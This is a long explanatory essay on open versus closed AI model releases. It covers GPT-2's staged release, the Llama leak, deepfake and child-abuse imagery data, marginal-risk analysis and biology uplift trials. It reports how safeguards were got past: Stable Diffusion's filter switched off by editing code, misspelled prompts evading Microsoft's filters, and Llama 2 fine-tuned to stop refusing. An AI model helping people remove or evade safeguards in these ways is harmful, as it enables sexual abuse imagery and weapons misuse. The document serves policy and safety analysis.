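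Other vulnerabilities cannot be fixed by sending out a patch. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete defence was to stop using master-key locks, one building at a time. Misuse of AI often exploits something even harder to replace. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which works because people recognise one another by voice, a habit few would want to give up.

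Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Attackers gain little if they could have made the discovery themselves or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Releasing weights matters most to people who can't afford to train the model, while releasing code matters most to people who could not write it from the paper. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, a remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

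They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases where misuse is possible, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so their analysis alone can't settle whether to publish.

They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish the work anyway. If every researcher reasons like this, somebody always will, so they think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a good rule before anyone has published, but by November 2019 a comparable model was already online, and OpenAI could no longer keep such a model out of circulation by withholding its own.

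GPT-2 fits the rest of their analysis fairly well. A government could have trained its own model, and someone who couldn't program would have had trouble using the weights. The group in between included spammers who had some technical skill but not the $50,000 for computing. Even they would have gained little, because GPT-2 was so unreliable that a person had to check its output.

Large social networks could train their own models. They also catch many fake accounts by looking at internet addresses, the timing of posts and links between users, which doesn't require a copy of GPT-2. University researchers had more to gain from the weights. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, had argued for publishing such models because the best detector of a model's text was the model itself. But in OpenAI's tests, detectors built on RoBERTa, which is not designed to write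 text, consistently beat those built on GPT-2 versions of similar size. Training them required many examples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May, including about 250,000 texts for each model size and setting.

Defenders could therefore get much of what they needed without the weights, which supports delaying their release. But the weights were of little use to attackers either, so the delay probably prevented very little harm.

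### Staged release and the move to APIs

Other developers soon tried similar precautions. The Grover team gave its largest models only to researchers who asked by email, then published them several months later. Hugging Face withheld some of its language models, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a smaller version of its own. Salesforce instead published its model in full, arguing that defenders needed such tools. By November, models larger than GPT-2 were public, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

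A remaining problem was that the developer chose its own testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

A staged release also fails if the weights leak early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days. Developers of downloadable models have still continued to use delays, as the Chinese company Z.ai did in 2026.

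OpenAI itself took a different approach with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, offering it through an API in June 2020 and keeping the weights private. The company explained, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, that an API makes it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI can change who has access, and that few organisations could run such a large model themselves. These are real advantages, and Brundage and colleagues had listed central access among their options in 2018. But OpenAI also charged for the API, and by then it had a commercial arm with Microsoft as a major investor. Safety and profit were now both reasons to keep the weights private, so outsiders had no good way to tell how much each had mattered.

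Conferences asked authors to consider harm but mostly left publication decisions to them. In 2020 NeurIPS required papers to include a statement of their broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. A year later it replaced the compulsory statement with questions about negative effects in its author checklist. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that had worked with OpenAI on the subject since 2019, published voluntary advice in 2021. Neither NeurIPS nor the coalition set a level of danger at which researchers should withhold a model.

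### How the warnings have held up

OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse to expect, but GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of it. By 2024, people were misusing better models in the ways OpenAI had predicted. That May, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel. They had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and articles, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had reached a much larger audience as a result. The operations had used OpenAI's hosted models, so keeping the weights private had not prevented the misuse, though it did let OpenAI detect it and close the accounts.

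Later models also became much more convincing. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, describes a large persuasion experiment in *Import AI 414*. In it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders at leading people towards both true and false answers.

Clark has been fairly critical of the 2019 forecasts. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark says that people who think about AI risk tend to foresee the right problems but have a poor record of predicting their timing, extent and severity. This is a serious weakness when someone uses a forecast to justify restrictions now. Clark still supports one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments systematically track what AI can do and how it spreads.

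The mistake about GPT-2 made later warnings easier to dismiss, but it isn't evidence that later models are harmless, since they can do far more. OpenAI's leaders came to doubt the policy of secrecy that followed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights (reposted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. The company released gpt-oss six months later.

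## Open replications, image generators and the Llama leak

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let outsiders pay to use the model but not examine its weights. A month later, volunteers on Discord formed a group called EleutherAI to build a version that anyone could download. Its founders included Connor Leahy, who had decided a year earlier not to publish a copy of GPT-2.

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* explains why the group now favoured release. It argues that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the GPT-3 paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could get such a model by enlarging a known design. In its view, keeping the weights private would not stop a rich government, but it did stop safety researchers with small budgets from looking inside a large model. The group would still not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one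 with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

### Rebuilding GPT-3

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the group's early members were programmers and hobbyists from outside AI research. The group released GPT-Neo and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. It also published the Pile, the 800 GB text collection used to train these models, and a program for running standard tests on language models. For GPT-NeoX-20B, it released weights saved every 1,000 steps of the 150,000-step training run, so that others could study how abilities develop (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*).

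Access to the weights and the training text made new experiments possible. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-J the beginnings of passages from the Pile and checked whether it continued them word for word. They estimated that it had memorised at least 1% of the collection. Outsiders could not run the same test on GPT-3, because OpenAI kept the training text private. Another group ran an experiment that no API allowed. They found weights in GPT-J that hold particular facts and edited them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

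In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism. He then used bots to post about 15,000 of the model's messages there in a day. Hugging Face blocked downloads of the fine-tuned model.

Meta was more cautious when it released OPT, a family of models built to match GPT-3, in May 2022. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest, which had 175 billion. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) said that a non-commercial licence would help prevent misuse, and that outside researchers needed the weights to work on problems such as bias.

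Meta also published the training team's logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team used 992 GPUs and that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the loss rose sharply, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, reduced the step size and tried again. *OPT 175B*, an outside analysis, calculates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Papers usually leave out this downtime, though anyone planning a large training run has to allow for it.

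By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for the largest model, and Meta (2022) had approved 668, or about one in seven. It gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an email address at a university or industrial laboratory, and a detailed plan. Their projects included protein design and translation for languages with little written text. The screening favoured established researchers and disadvantaged hobbyists like those who had started EleutherAI.

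BLOOM came out that same month, and anyone who accepted its responsible-use licence, which had 13 restrictions, could download it without applying. The BigScience project behind it grew out of Hugging Face and the French language-technology community. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and hundreds contributed directly. A French public grant let the project use 384 GPUs of the state-funded Jean Zay supercomputer for three and a half months.

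BLOOM's training text covered 46 human languages, while most large models of the time were trained mainly on English. Its translation quality was uneven across languages. On a 100-point scale for translation into English, BLOOM scored 37 from Swahili, compared with 30 for a much smaller specialised translation model. It scored only 4 from Yoruba, which means those translations were close to useless.

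| Model | Parameters | Published besides the weights | Who could download the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | Code, data, snapshots from training | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | Code, training logbook | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | Code, training log, a detailed account of the data | Anyone who accepted the licence |

EleutherAI was only partly right that others could easily copy GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts 23 months from the GPT-3 paper to OPT, the first successful deliberate copy. EleutherAI's own models never reached GPT-3's size. The main obstacle was the cost of computing power, estimated at $12 million for GPT-3's final training run and $1.7 million for OPT's. Running a finished model cost far less. Someone with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million words in a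 day for about $240, though setting it up might take a strong computer science graduate three months.

The same study lists publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that sped up the copies most, which supports EleutherAI's point about the paper. A related analysis, *Publication decisions for large language models*, estimates that having GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks. All these figures are rough, but the difference between the two groups is plausible because Meta already employed people who could write such code.

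### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

Stability AI, a London start-up, released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. The program starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step to produce a picture that fits the user's description. It could run on a good gaming graphics card, so people could make images at home without paying anyone or leaving a record on a company's server.

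The software came with a filter for sexual images. After the generator finished a picture, a second network turned it into a list of numbers, which was compared with stored lists for 17 sexual concepts. If any match was too close, the program returned a black square. The filter was a separate step in a program on the user's own computer and did not change what the generator could draw. Users could switch it off by editing a line of code. Researchers who reverse-engineered the filter found that it did not check for violence.

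Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, argued that users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally. In November 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion 2, trained on data with most of the nudity removed. Many users complained and kept using the old version. Two years later, version 1.5 still had over three million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

### Models of real people

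A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording of an identifiable person. Making one with Stable Diffusion usually requires fine-tuning, because the original model was trained on few pictures of most people. LoRA reduces the computing power needed by training a small correction instead of the whole network. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study, found model descriptions and tutorials that listed the requirements as about 20 photos, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

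Public records on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, listed 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five used LoRA, and one user had uploaded 975 of the models. The tag also covered people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

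They read the names and descriptions of 15,349 reasonably popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model, chosen from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women.

| Family | Variants examined | Made to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 7% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 29% |

Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many people used these models for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". Those figures probably understate sexual use, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people and uploaders had reason to be discreet. Some model descriptions still advertised that the training photos were pornographic. The study also missed models that people shared privately.

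### Child abuse imagery

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion web pictures and captions. Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel picked out entries that LAION's own software had rated as likely unsafe and checked them with a service that compares the digital fingerprints of pictures with those of known abuse images. He then searched for pictures similar to the matches and sent candidates to child protection organisations, which are allowed to check them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies had confirmed 1,008 of them.

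That is roughly one entry in 1.8 million, and the method would have missed previously unreported images. It is hard to say how much these images affected the generator. Thiel noted that a model could also combine what it had learned from ordinary photos of children and from adult pornography, so removing the illegal images would not be enough. LAION, a German non-profit, withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but the models already trained on the old list stayed online.

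The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, first investigated AI imagery in 2023. It found 20,254 AI-generated pictures posted on one dark-web forum in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The charity reported that offenders mainly used open models, which let them work offline with little chance of detection, and that some trained models on pictures of real victims.

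The Internet Watch Foundation's later counts show a shift to video. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, a rise of 14%. Of these, 3,440 were videos, compared with 13 the year before, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). If both years' totals cover the same kinds of material, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, and videos account for all of the growth. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

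These counts depend on where the analysts looked, but reports from victims have also increased. British children sent 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

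### Abuse through closed services

Such images come from closed models as well as open ones. In January 2024, fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where one post had more than 45 million views. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group that used Microsoft's hosted image generator and got past its filters with misspelled names and indirect descriptions.

A larger case began in late December 2025, when users of X asked Grok, a chatbot that xAI runs on its own servers, to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its broad definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear. Grok, a closed service with weak safeguards and a social network attached, may still have produced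 more of these images in that time than most open models do in a year.

Microsoft fixed its filters, and xAI restricted Grok within weeks under pressure from regulators, but nobody can do this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its weights are open. Open weights also let people train a model on a particular classmate or other victim and then use it without any company seeing the result. They are therefore clearly responsible for the trade in custom models that Hawkins and colleagues measured, and probably for much of the child abuse imagery, at least in the early years. The available totals don't show what shares of sexual deepfakes came from open and closed models, or how many offenders would have used a closed service or Photoshop instead.

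Hosting sites can still limit how easily people find these models. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 1,900 deepfake variants on Civitai in the sample they examined more closely and about 200 on Hugging Face, whose rules required the consent of the person shown. They found no model on either site for making realistic pictures of children, which Civitai banned and actively removed. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media.

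Lawmakers have mostly targeted the images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. In Britain, Parliament made it an offence in 2025 to create such images of adults, and the government introduced a bill against AI tools designed for making child abuse material. A general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion does not fit that description. The IWF wants developers to test models before release, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Producing child abuse material is a crime even for a tester, and in November 2025 the British government proposed an exception for authorised organisations.

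### How Llama reached the public

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests despite being more than ten times smaller, according to *LLaMA* (2023), largely because Meta had trained it on over three times as much text. At 4 bits per parameter, that version takes up 6.5 GB and fits on a laptop, while OPT-175B would take up 87.5 GB, so LLaMA was much more attractive to people without a data centre.

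Meta gave the Llama weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, a week after it began taking requests, someone posted a download link on 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the files spread quickly and that a user asked Meta, on its code page, to add the link. Meta replied that some people had tried to get round the approval process but that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. It later sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them.

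A simple calculation shows why such a gate is fragile. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 668 recipients, the number Meta had approved for OPT by July 2022, and a one in a thousand chance that each leaks the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 49%. At one in two hundred, it is 96%. Checking publications and email addresses might lower the chance that each recipient leaks, but a developer that wants many researchers to benefit has to approve more recipients. After a leak, access restrictions mainly affect people who follow rules. *Runaway LLaMA* made this point at the time, noting that Stanford researchers were withholding the weights of their own LLaMA variant while they talked to Meta.

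That variant was Alpaca, which Stanford announced ten days after the leak. LLaMA could continue a text but was not good at following instructions. The Stanford team used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for under $500, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them for under $100. In an informal comparison, the result behaved much like the OpenAI model, though it also made up facts. Another group spent around $300 to train a chatbot called Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, wrote software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook.

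The original licence still mattered to some developers. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, built a chatbot on LLaMA that others could use only for non-commercial purposes. *Transformer models* (2023) lists a second version that was built on EleutherAI's Pythia and licensed under Apache.

Critics blamed Meta for making the leak possible. In a Verge article excerpted in Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called opening such models a terrible idea. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They pointed out that LLaMA wrote a message in which someone pretends to be a person's son to ask for money, a request ChatGPT refused.

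There is little evidence of the predicted wave, though criminals did adopt open models to some extent. In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing scam emails, whose seller said it used GPT-J. But people could also get scam emails from ChatGPT by disguising the request, and most phishing doesn't reveal which model was used. The harm from the leaked LLaMA was therefore much harder to see than that from image models, whose pictures are themselves evidence.

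### From Llama 2 to Muse

Meta responded to the leak by releasing its next model, Llama 2, much more openly. The July 2023 release allowed commercial as well as research use and was free to all but companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta also tested the model for harmful answers and trained the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests.

Zuckerberg said openness would let more developers build on the technology and would improve safety, because more people could find and fix problems. In a 2024 letter he also made a commercial case, similar to the one he had given investors for open software, and said Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed system as it had depended on Apple's phones. The commercial argument was strong while Meta had no model business to protect. The safety argument is weaker, because finding a flaw does not fix the copies people already have.

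Biderman made a better case for scrutiny in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum. It argued that closed models also have dangers and that outsiders cannot properly study them, because companies may suspend the accounts of researchers who probe the models' limits. Biderman also wanted access to training data, which Meta did not provide.

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released, and in April 2026 it withheld the weights of a new model, Muse Spark. That August it published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September,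 Meta would not say whether it would release the weights.

Six weeks later, Meta released a large open model after all, with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The file name of the announcement's main picture refers to version 1.2, so Meta is probably publishing a model one step behind its best. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agrees that the released model is the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but places it behind the best Chinese ones.

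## How added risk is estimated, with the evidence from biology

People were already using other means to do most of the harm that critics of the LLaMA leak warned a downloadable model could do. Scammers, for example, wrote convincing emails long before 2023. Judging a release therefore means estimating how much harm it adds to what people could already do, which researchers call the marginal risk. Some of their most careful attempts to measure it have been in biology, because a deliberately started pandemic could kill millions of people.

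### Two positions on open models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. They accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm, and thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. They worried about later models that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

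They relied partly on Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that AI misuse is harder to fix than a software flaw, and added two practical points. First, the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, by their estimate, but anyone could run it on rented processors for about $4 an hour, and a few good answers might be enough to cause serious harm. Second, a security patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability will keep the old version.

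Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get some of the benefits of openness, such as staged release, private access for independently chosen auditors, and rewards for outsiders who report safety problems. These could replace some of the scrutiny that open weights allow, but they would do little for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers.

Others thought the danger was exaggerated. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought a few closed systems controlling what everyone reads would do more harm than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. Andrew Ng accused lobbyists for large companies of stirring up fear so that governments would burden their open competitors. CSET found many of the effects so hard to quantify that people tended to rely on their existing priorities.

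In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that before calling open models dangerous, researchers should compare them with web search, existing software and closed models. They found too little research to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. The 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which release or host open models.

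The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Seger and colleagues were mostly warning about models that did not exist yet, while Kapoor and colleagues were assessing the evidence on existing models.

### The six steps

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether open models will increase email fraud. Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, she first describes the scammers, their resources and how they would use a model. She then finds out how common this fraud already is and how well spam filters stop it. She needs this information before she can estimate what open models add, which may be very little if the filters catch machine-written scams as easily as human ones. Finally, she considers how defenders could adapt and states her assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

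Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse.

| Step | What the analyst should establish | Studies that omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do the harm, and how | None |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of it happens without open models | Cyberattacks, biology |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents it | Phishing, disinformation, sexual images of adults |
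| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biology |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could cope | Biology |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | Phishing, cyberattacks, biology, sexual images of adults |

Only a study of child abuse imagery, by David Thiel and two colleagues, fully covered all six steps. A study of voice-cloning scams addressed all six, but several only in part. The cyberattack entry is Seger and colleagues' own paper, which Kapoor and colleagues also thought was too vague about who the attackers would be.

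Omitting the fourth step matters most, because a model can write excellent scam emails without causing any more fraud. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, and they included studies that were not designed to compare open models with anything else.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also applies its framework for marginal (added) risk to two types of misuse. It rates the risk added by open models as considerable for fake sexual images, against which defences are weak, and low for automated searches for software flaws. Later models have made the second rating out of date. The US Commerce Department's 2024 report on open weights also used marginal risk as its test.

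The framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A worked example

Suppose N people attempt some harm each year. A share p₀ of them succeed without the release and a share p₁ succeed with it. Each success does an amount of harm S, and t is the time in years until an equal model would have appeared anyway. Then

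added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × S × t

The following numbers are purely illustrative. If 1,000 people try each year, and the release raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the number of extra successes is

1,000 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 2 a year

If another developer would publish an equal model in five months, this release accounts for only the first five months of that increase:

2 × 5/12 ≈ 0.8

The later successes still happen, but they would have happened without this release.

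Severity can change the conclusion. If each success costs a victim $10,000, the expected loss is about $8,000, and almost any benefit from the model outweighs it. If each success starts an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the same 0.8 expected successes mean about 83,000 expected deaths. A small error in the success rate, which hardly matters in the first case, could change the second estimate by thousands of deaths.

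Defenders can use the model too. If it helps them stop a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the number of successful attacks falls from 3 to 2.25 a year. The release then adds 1.25 successful attacks a year, or about 0.5 over five months. If defenders stop more than two thirds, the release reduces harm overall. But a release may also tempt more people to try. With 1,500 attempts and no new defences, there would be 4.5 successful attacks a year instead of 1.

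Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by 0.05 percentage points over the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only half a success a year. After the tenth release there are six successes a year, up from one before the first release.

The hardest quantity to find is p₁ − p₀. Researchers estimate it with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others without one.

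### Trials in 2025 and 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol.

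Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group got further on nearly all the intermediate steps. More of them also succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks gave a best estimate that chatbots multiplied success on the central tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35.

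In the worked example, where one person in 1,000 succeeds without help, that would mean about 0.3 extra successes a year, with a range of 0.3 fewer to 1.4 more. A very large effect on novices is therefore unlikely, at least for the chatbots of mid-2025, but the trial does not rule out a doubling. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

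Chatbots helped much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI. The chatbots often did better on their own than when novices used them.

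That study came from Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It had fewer participants than readers might expect from the precise range. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience typically did one long task each. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

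The two results are compatible because a novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but needs practice to keep cells alive. Watching someone do it may help more than reading about it.

Nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the chatbots' safeguards. If the safeguards on hosted models block so little, releasing weights removes less protection than it seems to, though hosts can close suspicious accounts, and that protection is lost when people run the model themselves.

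Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The biology part had 139 participants. One group used only the internet, another also had an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

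Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it appeared in both new and revised plans, was statistically significant, and was at least a tenth of the scale. By that standard, the model did not help materially with biology, but it did with radiological weapons. Experts still rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans. This strict rule prevents false alarms, but it could exclude a moderate, real improvement. Nobody tested whether the plans would work.

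Amazon responded to the radiological result with extra safety training and an updated content filter, and the model then passed a retest. Both measures would have been much less effective at protecting a downloadable model.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds that AI gives limited help in the laboratory and more on digital tasks. It suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Large trials of novices can easily miss this group. The review also reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus. The chatbots in Hong and colleagues' trial often gave wrong answers on one of the central tasks, so the trial may understate what newer models can do.

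### What the first studies measured

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) was the first prominent study of open weights and biological weapons. It describes a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, the original and one that the organisers' team had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The original usually refused, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information. The study did not compare the models with the internet as a source of this information.

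Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however well developers safeguarded the models. Their hackathon showed that refusals in a downloadable model offered little protection. But it had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the altered model added. It also did not test whether participants could have used the information.

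Two trials published early in 2024 did include that comparison. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and some also using a chatbot. According to Gupta and colleagues, experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. A trial with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect, and this one used models from the summer of 2023.

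OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some had only the internet, and others could also use the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI still thought the experts' result was worth further study, and the result fits the idea that people with training benefit more.

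Kapoor and colleagues cited both trials as evidence that chatbots added little to the internet. That was a fair reading of the results at the time, but the trials did not test better models. By 2025, Anthropic's own small trials had found that models gave notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, this finding contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, a closed model.

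### Testing a model at its worst

Most of these trials measure what people do with a model as its developer supplies it. Someone who downloads the weights can also train the model to be more dangerous, so a developer considering releasing the weights needs to know how dangerous that training could make it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before publishing the model in August 2025. For biology, the researchers gathered tasks related to creating a biological threat, let the model browse the web, and rewarded it for good results. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

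OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level. The company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached that level even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored the same or nearly the same. Wallace and colleagues allowed that gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' abilities in biology.

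This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether the published version refuses dangerous questions. Few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist. The tests also scored the model's answers rather than what a person could do with them. OpenAI was judging its own product, and comparing it with a closed model whose use it can monitor.

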